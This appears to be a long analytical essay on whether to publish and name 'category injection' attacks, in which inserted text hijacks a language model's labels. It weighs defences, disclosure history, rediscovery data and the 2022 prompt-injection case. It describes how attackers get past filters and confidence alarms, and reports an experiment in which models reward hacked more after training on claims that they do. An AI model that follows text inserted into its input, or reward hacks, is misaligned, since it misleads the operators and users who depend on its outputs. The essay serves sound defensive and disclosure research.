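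Publishing a conjecture is fine, and this one might lead to a useful experiment, but naming a class on argument alone causes problems. The proposed class of "semantic layer" attacks covers a poisoned training set, a doctored picture and a campaign to mislead government officials, so a developer defending against it wouldn't know what to test or when the defence had succeeded. Other researchers can't easily tell whether their own attacks belong to the class. The vagueness does little to hinder attackers, who need only one idea that works and can test it themselves. Anyone who publishes such a conjecture should label it as one and say what result would count against it.

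### Do the existing defences fail?

An obvious defence for a text classifier is to send an article to a person whenever the model isn't confident in its answer. In the main test by Yao and colleagues, this looked good by one measure on four of the five systems. In random pairs of one hijacked and one unaltered answer, the model was less confident in the hijacked answer 86–90% of the time. On the fifth system, confidence was little better than chance at telling the two apart.

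A working alarm also needs a threshold, and false alarms take up editors' time. The researchers used 100 set-aside articles to choose a threshold that would trigger the alarm on at most 5% of unaltered articles, then tested it on 200 new ones. The alarm missed 51–70% of the hijacks caused by their simplest inserted note on the three hosted systems, and 87–97% on the other two.

It may seem odd that an alarm could rank hijacks so well and miss most of them. Suppose that a system gives these confidence levels for 100 unaltered articles (the numbers are invented):

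| Confidence in the chosen label | Unaltered articles |
|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 88 |
| 0.70 to 0.79 | 7 |
| Below 0.70 | 5 |

For example, a hijacked article might come back with a confidence of 0.80, lower than 88 of the 100 unaltered articles. If the alarm may flag at most five unaltered articles, it can go off only below 0.70, so it misses the hijack. A threshold high enough to catch it would also send twelve unaltered articles to the editors. The hijack ranks as suspicious mostly because so many unaltered articles get very confident answers, but the threshold depends on the few that get doubtful ones. In the real experiment, the thresholds for the three hosted systems fell between 0.62 and 0.70.

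The 51–70% figure is rough because the researchers hadn't planned this measure in advance and the uncertainty ranges for individual systems run from 21% to 100%. Still, four runs on the hosted systems gave results between 42% and 76%, so the alarm clearly misses a large share. Text written with the alarm in mind got past it even more often.

Li and Shan tried to disguise the category labels so that an attacker wouldn't know which ones the model was using. Their program replaces "positive" and "negative" with substitutes such as "green" and "red", shows the model a few examples so it can infer what they mean, and translates the answer back. If an inserted instruction names a real label, that label is no longer a permitted answer. They tested nine models on 200 film reviews with one type of inserted instruction, and compared the results with those from prompts that gave the same examples with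 the real labels.

Accuracy under attack depended heavily on the choice of substitutes. GPT-5 classified 93% of the reviews correctly without an attack. Under attack, its average accuracy was 49% when the examples used the real labels, 61% with the best substitutes, "happy" and "sad", and 2% with two strings of punctuation marks. At least one of the eight substitute pairs beat the real labels for seven of the nine models, but none did for GPT-4o-mini or Mistral Large. Some of the improvements were only about one percentage point, and picking the best of eight pairs after seeing the results will produce a few gains that small by luck.

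Li and Shan didn't test an attacker who knew the substitutes, or one who redefined a category over several turns of a conversation. Khan and P tried a related defence on Laya, renaming the options as single letters. This reduced the success of new sentence attacks by about 29%, but attacks that tampered with the options themselves became more successful. Text that conveyed an option's meaning without its name could also influence the undefended model. Hiding the labels therefore weakens one way of aiming the attack, but the model still can't reliably tell evidence from interference.

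The study by Khan and P, published in November 2026, addresses the difference between a class and its instances most directly. They split their attack families into two groups and let the defences use only the first. They used that group to write a filter that removes suspicious sentences and characters, and recorded a digital fingerprint of its code before they had any results for the second group, so that anyone could check that they hadn't adjusted the filter afterwards. They used 566 short texts that a language model had written and labelled.

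On the fine-tuned version of Laya, the filter cut the success rate of the inserted text it was built to stop by 72%, from 23% to 6.5%. It cut the success rate of new families of sentences by only 27%, from 37% to 27%. The filter did not reduce accuracy on unaltered texts, so a company that tested it only on known attacks would have good reason to think it worked.

A second filter, which Khan and P wrote with the new families in mind, reduced those sentences to 15.5%. Much of the difference between the two filters therefore came from what the people who wrote them knew. This supports telling defenders about new attacks, but the next family may get past the second filter, as these families got past the first.

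They also simulated a more persistent attacker, who could try 34 new strings on each text and keep whichever worked best:

| Defence | Average string succeeds | Best of 34 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 87% |
| Filter built from known families | 18% | 84% |
| Filter written with new families in mind | 13% | 54% |
| Retraining on known families | 5% | 58% |
| Retraining and the second filter | 3% | 35% |

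The first column better fits an attacker who submits one article to a newspaper and never sees the probabilities, while the second better fits one who can query the same model privately as often as they like. The second column shows the most that anyone could achieve by choosing among those 34 handwritten strings, but an attacker who used a computer to search for better ones might do more damage. Khan and P recall that researchers in the related field of adversarial examples broke thirteen published defences that had already passed their designers' own tests against informed attackers.

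The results on Laya roughly reflect the current state of defences. The best combination of defences made the average attack fail nearly every time but left about a third of the texts open to an attacker willing to keep trying. Laya is one small model tested on artificial data, and most of the retrained versions were trained only once, so the exact figures may not carry over to a commercial system. The gap between how well defences stop known and unknown attacks seems more likely to carry over.

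### How this step goes wrong

Testing one model isn't enough to show how serious an attack is. In Li and Shan's experiment, the same inserted instruction lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 93% to 47.5%, but GPT-4o's only from 90.5% to 85%. A researcher who tested only one of them would have reported either a severe effect or a minor one. Choosing the newer model would not have been safer, since that was GPT-5. Khan and P mention an earlier study in which an inserted sentence produced the attacker's choice in 1.8% of cases on a hosted decision model, whereas their own new commands did so in 59% of cases on the released version of Laya. The tests differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a good reason not to generalise from either. At least one of the models tested should be open, so that other people can repeat the experiment.

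Researchers can rename an old attack in good faith, because similar attacks go by several names. It's better to search for the attack's effect than for a name, check the catalogues that defenders use, and then run the defences built for the nearest named attack. If those defences work as well on the supposed new class as on the old one, the case for a new name is weak. Khan and P set a good example by stating that their sentence attacks repeat and extend earlier work, that they claim no new attack algorithm, and that their literature search was not exhaustive.

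**Claiming that there is no defence when partial ones exist.** The retraining results alone would make that claim false for inserted sentences on Laya. Khan and P also tested a check that deletes the option names from a text and measures how much the answer changes. It flagged 67% of successful new attacks and wrongly flagged 8% of unaltered texts, on categories and languages that they hadn't used to set it up. It didn't work against altered characters. A newspaper could be much safer if it combined a check like this with the editor's approval that David C suggests, though the model itself would still be vulnerable.

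Sometimes a defence seems to be missing only because nobody has tested it. Yao and colleagues didn't test prompts that told the model to ignore instructions inside the article, or separate programs that inspect the text before the model sees it. They acknowledge this and don't claim that their attack has no defence. A finder who wants to make that claim should first try the simple measures a recipient is likely to suggest, then report how often the attack succeeded against each one, on which models and on what date. After those tests, it may well be accurate to say that the finder found no complete defence, but saying that none exists would require knowing about every defence that anyone could build.

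## What publication would give attackers

A finder without a complete defence needs to estimate the uplift, meaning what attackers could do with the publication that they couldn't do without it. That depends on how much the publication reveals, how serious the attack is, how many attackers already know about it, and how many more would use it once it was public. Most of the evidence on the last two comes from ordinary software.

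### Names, explanations and working prompts

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. His categories include data hazards, which come from specific details such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and idea hazards, which come from a general idea because a capable person may be able to work out the details. They also include attention hazards, which come from pointing to something that may already be public. There are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker who learns which ones are promising has less searching to do.

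Here is how the three might apply to the attack on the news program:

| What the finder publishes | Data hazard | Idea hazard | Attention hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name "category injection" | None | Some, because the name hints at the method | Yes |
| An explanation of why inserted text changes labels | Little | Yes | Yes |
| A prompt that moves football reports to "world news" | Yes | Yes, if readers can work out why it succeeds | Yes |

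With ordinary software, an expert may need a long time to turn an explanation into a working attack. A category-injection attack may be a sentence of plain English, so withholding the prompt gives less protection than withholding attack code usually does. Withholding the prompt still helps somewhat, because finding a sentence that works takes trial and error, as in Khan and P's simulation of a persistent attacker.

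A paper can also help attackers without printing any attack text. If it shows which of five systems was easiest to hijack, and with which kind of text, an attacker knows where to start. Bostrom similarly argues that in defence planning generally, the better people focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary.

Secrecy can attract attention too. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because anyone who notices may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A finder who announced a devastating attack on every language model and refused to say anything more would probably prompt others to look for it.

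Bostrom catalogued these harms but didn't try to estimate how large or common they are. Someone who finds an attack still needs a way to judge how serious it is.

### A draft scale for severity

When Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 returned from a suspension in 2026, the company published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, a scale for grading jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking. Anthropic has been working on the scale with its Glasswing programme partners. Its four measures weren't designed for category-injection attacks, but the last column shows how the scale's questions might be adapted.

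| Measure | Question about a jailbreak | Possible question about a category-injection attack |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they have? | Which decisions can attackers now change that they couldn't before? |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | How many models, sorting tasks and labels does it work on? |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | How much trial and error does it take to change a label? |
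| Discoverability | How easily can attackers obtain the technique? | The same |

Assessors add up the four scores to get a level from 0 to 4, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, they rate the jailbreak 0. Otherwise, they can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it, for example, because nobody can fix the weakness soon, which would apply to an attack class with no defence.

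Publishing a technique mainly affects its discoverability score. That score is 0 if the technique takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted person is keeping it confidential, and it rises to the maximum once the technique is public. A paper that includes a ready-made prompt could also make the attack easier to weaponize.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a software flaw. If a jailbroken model had found this flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious because it would have given the attacker something new. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. The jailbreak therefore falls to level 0, although the model has done essentially the same thing.

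An attack can still do harm after it is published. In the example, the flaw that the model found became public, so finding it again was worth little, but publishing the jailbreak technique would have raised the technique's discoverability score. A wrong label also doesn't lose its value the way knowledge of an old flaw does. If inserted text gets an unqualified applicant past a screening program, it is just as useful to the next applicant unless the employer has changed something.

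Taken literally, the scale would rate most category-injection attacks 0, because its capability measure concerns skill in hacking and the label "world news" doesn't help anyone hack. The assessor would stop at that 0, even if the attack worked on every model and had no defence. The exception is an attack on a classifier used as a safeguard. Fable 5's classifiers, for example, sort requests about hacking into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and the scale would apply as written to text that got a prohibited request labelled as benign.

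Anthropic also has an interest in how the scale works, because it sells the model whose jailbreaks the scale would grade. It hopes that developers and governments will use the scale to discuss how dangerous those jailbreaks are, and a low score would help it argue for keeping a model available. The baseline also moves in developers' favour as other public tools improve, because the same jailbreak then offers attackers less that is new. But Anthropic has ruled out lowering scores, which a developer that wanted only low scores would not have done, and it has asked for criticism of the draft. The four questions seem sound, but someone other than the model's developer should do the scoring.

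### Whether attackers know already

People who favour publishing often reply that attackers already know about the attacks, so only defenders would learn anything. Studies of rediscovery, in which someone else independently finds the same flaw, give some idea of how often this is true of ordinary software.

In 2017 the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, studied a private collection of software flaws and the attack programs written for them. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that the chance of someone else discovering a given flaw was less than 1% in the first 90 days and 5.7% within a year. The attack programs lasted an average of 6.9 years before the flaws they used became public. The collection was small and may have been unusual. The study measured how often flaws became public, so it would not count flaws that criminals found and kept secret.

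Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, got a higher figure with a different method. They collected 2,679 records of flaws, nearly all of them serious, and counted how many had been reported by at least two independent finders. Most people stop reporting a flaw once a patch is out, so in practice this measures rediscovery between the first report and the patch.

| Software | Flaws | With a second finder | Rate |
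|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are corrected figures. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported the original July estimate of 15–20% within a year for Android, Chrome and Firefox. That estimate counted duplicates that Google's testing system generated automatically and repeat reports from the same person. The researchers removed these and published the revision in October.

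The corrected rate is probably still too low. Two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. Criminals who find a flaw have little reason to report it. A flaw that stays unpatched for longer also gives other people more time to find it.

Despite these problems, both studies suggest that attackers cannot be assumed to know about a given software flaw already. Even for Android, nearly four in five of the serious flaws had no recorded second finder. But more than 60% of the recorded rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report.

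An attack class against language models may be easier to rediscover, because a second finder who comes across just one instance has a good chance of noticing the wider weakness. Herr and colleagues suggest that flaws with several finders may simply be easier to find. They cite figures from Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes, showing that a second person reported 16.9% of flaws in its most severe group, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two. These studies predate the AI tools that have made bugs much easier to find.

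Dahlman's test of how much effort a discovery took is some guide here too. The software figures are a more reasonable starting point for an attack that took months to find than for one found quickly. Even then, a second person may reach the same attack by a very different route and with far less effort.

### How many more attackers would use it

Even if some attackers know about a flaw, many others can learn of it from publication. The best-known measurement of this comes from Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras of the anti-virus company Symantec. They searched records of files downloaded on 11 million computers for malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws, then checked which files had appeared before the flaw was public.

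The Register (2012) reported on 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure between 2008 and 2011, including 11 that nobody had previously connected with such attacks. A typical attack lasted 312 days, so attackers in these cases had already known about the flaws for most of a year. After disclosure, however, the number of attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000.

That example uses the largest increase, and a typical increase could be much smaller. The data came from Symantec customers who had agreed to share it and who may not represent other computer users. The study covered only flaws that attackers were using before disclosure, so it can't show how often publication causes new attacks.

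*Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) estimates that attackers exploit only about 15% of published flaws. Attacks are also spread very unevenly across flaws. In one analysis of 20 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, two reportedly accounted for millions of attacks worldwide, while most accounted for only a few dozen each. An average is therefore a poor guide for someone deciding whether to publish, because publication will most likely lead to few attacks but has a small chance of leading to a great many.

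Publishing working code seems to make attacks more likely. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, an industry study, found that flaws with public attack code were exploited nearly 15 times as much as flaws without it, and across six times as many organisations. When the code came out before a patch, attacks began 98 days earlier on average. Some of the difference must arise because people prefer to write code for flaws worth attacking. Still, the result fits Bostrom's distinction between an idea and the data needed to use it. Any code published for an attack class with no fix would also come out before a patch.

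### Copied text in résumés

Changing how a program labels a document may take only copying and pasting, so the people who do it may not think of themselves as attackers. Breaking into a computer, by contrast, usually takes some skill, even with code someone else wrote.

Job applications are a good example. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (September 2025), Akdemir and Levy described text they had found hidden in real résumés sent to Indeed, the job-search company where both worked. The text, which human recruiters were unlikely to see, contained instructions for any AI model reading it to rate the applicant highly. Many of the examples used popular phrases already circulating online as a way to beat screening programs.

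This is a simple kind of category injection. In the system that Akdemir and Levy tested, a language model compares a résumé with each of an employer's criteria and gives one of five labels. The lowest label, 0, means that nothing in the résumé shows or implies that the applicant meets the criterion. The attack succeeds if adding the hidden text makes 0 significantly less common.

The researchers tested ten inserted texts on five models, with 24 combinations of prompts and defences, for a total of 1,200 experiments. The data covered 1,564 pairings of an applicant with a job, chosen because each had at least one 0. One newer model, o4-mini, resisted all ten texts without any special defence. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, also resisted them once the researchers added a defence suited to the task and explicit warnings about inserted instructions.

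The study shows that people copy attack text once it is easy to find, which is some of the most direct evidence available about publishing a working prompt. It doesn't show how many applicants do this or whether it got any of them an interview. The phrases also seem to have spread as tips among job seekers, so the study can't show how often people copy from research papers. Most of these applicants would find an explanation less useful without a phrase to copy, but one person who understood it could write a phrase and post it for everyone else.

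Copied phrases are also easier to defend against, because defenders can collect them and test their systems on them. The experiments used ten new texts modelled on those in the résumés, and the successful defences worked against those ten. This does not guarantee that they would stop an attacker who writes something different, as Khan and P found with their filter.

### How one attack improved in eight months

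Other researchers can also strengthen a published attack. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, December 2025) describes a jailbreak that attacks how a model interprets a word. It scored 31% on GPT-4o, 15% on o1, 16% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 88% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Yona and colleagues told safety teams at several leading AI companies about the attack well before publication and sent advance copies of the paper to everyone they thought it could affect. They said they would release their code but not the full set of harmful examples. They left testing defences to later work.

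In August 2026, Zhu, Huang and colleagues published a stronger version of the attack in *ICO*. They tested both attacks on the same five models, four of them newer than any in the first paper's main comparison. The original attack fully succeeded in 33.2% of attempts on average, and the new one in 86.0%. On GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate rose from 6.0% to 57.5%. The new attack averaged 74.6% across separate tests with text and with images.

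The two papers scored success differently, so the original 31% on GPT-4o and the later 86.0% aren't directly comparable. Comparing 33.2% with 86.0% is much better, because Zhu and colleagues ran both attacks on the same requests.

A finder estimating uplift in December 2025 could reasonably have thought that the attack added little, because in the first paper's own comparison an already public method scored 98% on GPT-4o and the new one scored 31%. Eight months later, the improved attack fully succeeded more often than every other method Zhu and colleagues compared it with, on all five models. An estimate based only on the first version would have missed this, so the finder of a new class also has to consider how much the attack could improve, which is much harder to judge.

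Zhu and colleagues cite the December paper and built on the same idea, but someone might have developed the stronger attack without it. Researchers testing models developed both versions, so the sequence doesn't show that criminals used either. The original attack's continuing success doesn't prove that the advance warnings achieved nothing, because several of the later models were small, cheap versions and the AI companies may have protected their larger models better.

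### Published attacks as training data

A publication about an AI model can also affect later models, because developers train them on large amounts of public text. A description of bad behaviour might therefore make a later model more likely to behave that way.

Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. They produced one set of documents claiming that Claude often does this and another claiming that it does not. They trained models of five sizes on these documents, then tested whether the models would mislead the user or break other rules in writing tasks, whether they would flatter the user's political views, and whether they would exploit faults in the code that graded their work.

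The largest model's rate of reward hacking roughly doubled with the documents claiming that Claude reward hacks. These documents made general claims and gave no examples of a model doing it. It was not obvious in advance that a claim like "Claude often reward hacks" would make a model do so.

One commentator on the experiment considered whether people should stop discussing new AI threats in public and instead tell only those who could act on them, so that the descriptions never reached the training data. But researchers outside the large companies would then know less about the most serious threats, and discussions would lose the knowledge people contribute on public forums.

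The same commentator gave four reasons for calm. First, the experiment needed a lot of text. The larger set of documents had about 112 million words, roughly as many as 11,000 papers of 10,000 words each. Most of the effect appeared after about two-fifths of that, which is still far more than a small group could write about one threat. Second, Anthropic's usual later training, which rewards a model for being helpful, honest and harmless, cancelled the increase. Third, the documents claiming that Claude does not reward hack made it reward hack less. Fourth, the most important threats may already be public, though the commentator found this implausible because people can describe threats more realistically as AI advances.

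The commentator concluded that most discussion could stay public, but that it was safer to keep a threat private if it was new, very hard to think of, or especially horrific. Someone with a new category-injection attack could reasonably say that it meets the first condition and perhaps the second.

The experiment isn't a close match for this case, however, because Hu and colleagues measured what a model tends to do itself, whereas category injection depends on text that somebody else inserts. Training a model on many accounts of models that follow inserted notes might make it more likely to follow them, and training it on accounts of models that ignore such notes might make it less likely to, but the experiment tested neither. A simpler risk is that a model trained on a description of the attack could explain it to a user or help write new versions.

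Developers could reduce these risks by leaving such descriptions out of the training data, and researchers could still publish. But a model that has never read about an attack may be worse at helping people detect it. Based on the figures from this experiment, one paper would probably have very little effect on a model's own behaviour. People who read the paper and copy the attack are a more immediate concern.

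## What publication would give defenders

Once an attack is published, developers can try to repair their models, and researchers outside those companies can test other systems and look for defences. Operators, the companies that build a model into a product such as the news program, can keep the model away from decisions where a wrong label would be serious. Buyers and regulators learn what questions to ask. If the attack has a name, people who come across different instances can tell they are looking at the same problem.

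Prompt injection is the best available test of how large these benefits are. One company reported the weakness privately in 2022, other people publicly demonstrated and named it four months later, and after four years it still has no complete fix. The company first noticed the weakness in a model classifying text, so the private report was about a category-injection attack.

### Four months of private reporting

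According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the AI safety company emailed OpenAI on 3 May 2022 about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI's customers were building into their own software. OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. The main events of that year were:

| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 May | Preamble reports the weakness to OpenAI |
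| 4 May | Preamble sends more examples |
| 19 May | Preamble sends ideas for reducing the risk |
| 5 September | Preamble staff and a Tufts University researcher post a paper |
| 11 or 12 September | Riley Goodside, a data scientist, demonstrates the attack on Twitter |
| 12 September | Simon Willison, a programmer, names it "prompt injection" |
| 15 September | Twitter users hijack a company's GPT-3 bot |
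| 22 September | Preamble makes its private report public |

Nearly everything known about what happened in May comes from Preamble. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) and *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Rossi, Michel and colleagues, 2024) both repeat the company's claim, apparently from its own account. The September paper, *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*, is firmer evidence because Branch, Cefalu and colleagues (2022) mention their report to OpenAI in it and posted it a week before the weakness was named.

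The experiments in that paper were small. Branch and colleagues wrote 40 instructions that each asked for a false label, and compared each model's answers before and after inserting them. People checked whether the answer's meaning had changed. The reported success rates were 42.5% for BERT, an older language model, and 67.5% for two of its relatives. For GPT-3, the model that mattered most, the researchers showed one example, in which the false label came out nearly 14 percentage points ahead of the correct one. BERT and its relatives fill in missing words and had no training in following instructions, so the inserted text may have worked mainly by mentioning another label, as it did in Khan and P's tests on Laya. Branch and colleagues nonetheless correctly called the weakness in GPT-3 a major security vulnerability.

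It's hard to find anything the private report achieved. Preamble's timeline lists no repair and no public warning from OpenAI. Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* explains that GPT-3 had no quick, easy fix and that the weakness was still there months later, when more researchers found it. OpenAI may have worked on the problem without telling anyone. But companies were already building products by joining their own instructions to text from strangers, and they had no way of knowing that this was dangerous. If they had been told, they could have redesigned those products that summer. The only company Preamble's timeline mentions telling is OpenAI, which didn't know how to fix the model.

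Secrecy didn't last long either. Goodside published his demonstration a little over four months after the first email. He could have seen the paper, which was then about a week old, but The Decoder says he noticed the problem himself. If so, he rediscovered it fairly quickly.

### What the name added

In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) named the attack after SQL injection and explained why it mattered to anyone writing software that used GPT-3. Readers then tested the obvious defences in public. Willison had hoped for a version of GPT-3 that took instructions and data separately, but Niel Thiart pointed out that OpenAI already had a model with two such fields and that it was still vulnerable. Goodside suggested a way of quoting the untrusted text, and Brian Mastenbrook found an attack that seemed to get past it. Marco Buono gave an example of inserted text fooling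 a second model meant to detect it. Preamble, by contrast, had sent its ideas for reducing the risk to one company, where nobody outside could test them.

The name also connected reports that a reader might not have put together. The title of the Branch paper, from September, contains neither "prompt" nor "injection", and Willison learned of the paper through a comment on Hacker News, a technology forum. The AI Incident Database now has four reports attached to its entry *GPT-3-Based Twitter Bot Hijacked Using Prompt Injection Attacks*, and one of them, *Report 2076*, is the Branch paper. Someone who looks up the hijacked bot can therefore find an earlier study of text that changes classifications.

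News of the attack spread within days. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) was using the name "prompt injection" by 16 September. Rossi and colleagues later found 123 English-language papers, most of them preprints, that discussed prompt injection as a threat and were published between May 2022 and September 2023. David C notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, now ranks prompt injection first among attacks on applications built with language models. NIST's taxonomy includes it too. These catalogues give security teams that have never read the research a reason to check for the problem.

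Attackers were just as quick. A recruitment start-up released its Twitter bot three days after Willison's post, and people immediately made it repeat whatever they liked. Jon Cefalu, who found the weakness at Preamble, announced the release of the private report in a comment on Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection/Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022), citing the news coverage and the use of the attack "in the wild". Rossi and colleagues found that by 2023 there were websites where people shared and voted on attack prompts.

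It's unclear from this history how much of the difference was due to the name. Goodside's memorable demonstration spread widely at the same time and might have been enough on its own. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat also appeared within the next six months, giving many more people a reason to study language models. Even so, the public account reached people who could at least test defences or change their products, whereas the private report went to one company, which couldn't repair the weakness.

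A name can also mislead people. Rossi and colleagues observed that "jailbreaking" had become nearly a synonym for prompt injection, and their own introductory example is a jailbreak. The comparison with SQL injection caused a more serious misunderstanding, because SQL injection has a complete fix. Willison wrote in an April 2023 update that an equivalent fix for language models looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current design. David C calls the comparison dangerous because security professionals who know SQL injection tend to assume that prompt injection works the same way. "Category injection" has the same drawback, and anyone who publishes under that name should state early that no equivalent of the SQL fix is known.

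### Whether publication makes developers repair faster

The main evidence that publication puts useful pressure on companies is still Arora's work on ordinary software. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to measure how long companies took to release patches. At any given moment, a company that had not yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was public.

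As an invented example, suppose the company has a 2% chance of releasing the patch on any day while a flaw is secret. Publication would raise that to nearly 5%, and the average wait would fall from 50 days to a little over 20. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, estimated that immediate disclosure brought a patch forward by almost 29 days.

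Companies also patched severe flaws sooner and responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled. The 2006 version suggests that CERT/CC may have had better communication with the companies, or that the companies valued its analysis. If either explanation is right, the effect of publication depends partly on who publishes.

The result depends on how one analyses the data. The 2016 blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (The Shape of Code) used data that Arora and colleagues had shared. In the raw figures, publicly disclosed flaws took longer to patch than privately reported ones. The blogger suspected that people report the most dangerous flaws privately and that companies fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other differences, the blogger concluded that patches for privately reported flaws took about 35% longer, but warned that the model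 fitted poorly and that the calculation involved some "hand waving".

That conclusion looks doubtful. In this type of model, a positive effect means an earlier patch, and the blogger's average effect for private reports is positive. If the post describes its variables correctly, private reports led to faster patches, the opposite of what it concludes. The original study is better evidence because a second public dataset gave a consistent result. But the data are from the early 2000s, and the disputed re-analysis is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact figure.

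Even if the figure is right, it concerns flaws that companies could fix. In the data behind the blog post, 2,081 of 2,242 records ended with a patch, so publication could mainly affect when the patch arrived.

It would also be hard to run the same study on language models, because there is no obvious patch date to record. Suppose a developer retrains a model and the attack's success rate falls from 30% to 3%. A persistent attacker can still exploit the flaw. A researcher who counts the retraining as a patch will conclude that developers respond well, but one who counts only complete repairs will conclude that no developer has ever responded. The poor response to Bad Characters is another reason for doubt.

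Publication may still make developers work on partial defences sooner. That would be worth a good deal, but Arora and colleagues didn't measure it.

### Avoiding what nobody can repair

In December 2025 David C still warned that no product could remove the risk of prompt injection, and the hijacked news articles in Yao and colleagues' study show that the original form of the attack still worked in 2026. Anyone who supported naming the weakness in 2022 because they expected a cure has so far been wrong.

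The lack of a cure counts against naming prompt injection only if a cure was the main benefit. In the first week, operators could already avoid designs that depended on the model ignoring hostile text. Willison (2022) drew this conclusion in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, four days after naming the problem. He knew how to prevent SQL injection but had no reliable defence against prompt injection, and he wanted one before he committed to releasing any software exposed to it.

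Defenders can avoid the risk and still use language models. David C describes a simple rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing someone's text, it should have no more power than that person. A model that reads emails from strangers, for instance, should not have access to tools that a stranger couldn't use. David C also cites two 2025 papers on designing systems this way, one of them by researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH.

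For a program that only sorts things, the rule is another reason to require an editor's approval. A freelance reporter who submits an article isn't allowed to send alerts or change the sports editor's queue, so a label based on the freelancer's text shouldn't trigger either action without approval. An operator can add this requirement without knowing how the attack is worded or waiting for the developer.

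Once operators know what to look for, they can also monitor for attacks. An attacker usually has to try several versions, so David C recommends keeping enough records to notice the failed attempts. For example, a news site might notice one contributor submitting the same match report six times with slightly different notes.

Buyers can also use this knowledge. David C tells them to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to look for suppliers who can explain how they reduce it. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Atlas web browser in October 2025, Willison (2025) complained in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* that the launch had given few details about this risk. Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, then posted a long public answer that addressed prompt injection by name. Outsiders would have found it much harder to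 press OpenAI on a weakness that only OpenAI and Preamble knew about.

But OpenAI did release the browser, three years after the problem became widely known in the field. The recruitment start-up released its bot the same week the attack was in the news. Nobody seems to have counted how many companies dropped or changed a risky product because of what they had read, and counting them would be difficult because a product that a company decides not to build rarely leaves a public record. The evidence that publication leads companies to avoid risky products is therefore mostly good advice, with little to show how many people followed it.

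The history of SQL injection suggests that publishing an attack may not bring defences quickly. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but David C puts the peak in attacks at around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. He fears the same will happen with language models, because companies are adding them to most of their software.

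Operators can't avoid a danger they have never heard of, so publication can help them even if no fix follows. The lack of a fix after four years is a fair reason not to promise that publication will lead to one, but it is a much weaker reason not to publish, particularly when the attack had stayed secret for only four months.

### Whether anyone tests for named attacks

Once an attack has a name, developers will hopefully test new models against it. They often use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for comparing models. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, May 2026) measures the share of published research on attacks that public benchmarks cover.

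The researchers used a language model to extract every attack mentioned in 932 papers from 2023 to 2026, and had 2,521 distinct attacks after merging duplicates. They sorted these into a taxonomy of 507 types, including 106 they had added themselves because the attacks seemed possible or appeared in other security writing. They then drew up a grid with four rows for the attacker's goal and six columns for the kind of defence the attack gets around, and marked which of the 24 cells at least one benchmark tests.

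| What the attacker wants | Attack types | Cells tested, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 377 | 4 |
| Control of the system or its tools | 68 | 1 |
| Private information | 35 | 1 |
| To disrupt the service or run up its costs | 27 | 0 |
| Total | 507 | 6 of 24 |

Three benchmarks cover the six tested cells, though two of the cells are only partly covered. HarmBench covers the first row, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover prompt injection against AI agents that use tools. The researchers checked three more benchmarks, which added no new cells.

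The figure of 6 in 24 understates coverage in one respect, because five cells contain no attack types and the cells with tests include most of the heavily studied attacks. Weighted by the number of attack types, coverage is about 80%. This overstates coverage, because a cell counts as covered if a benchmark tests anything in it. HarmBench, for example, uses 18 attack methods, but its four cells contain 364 types.

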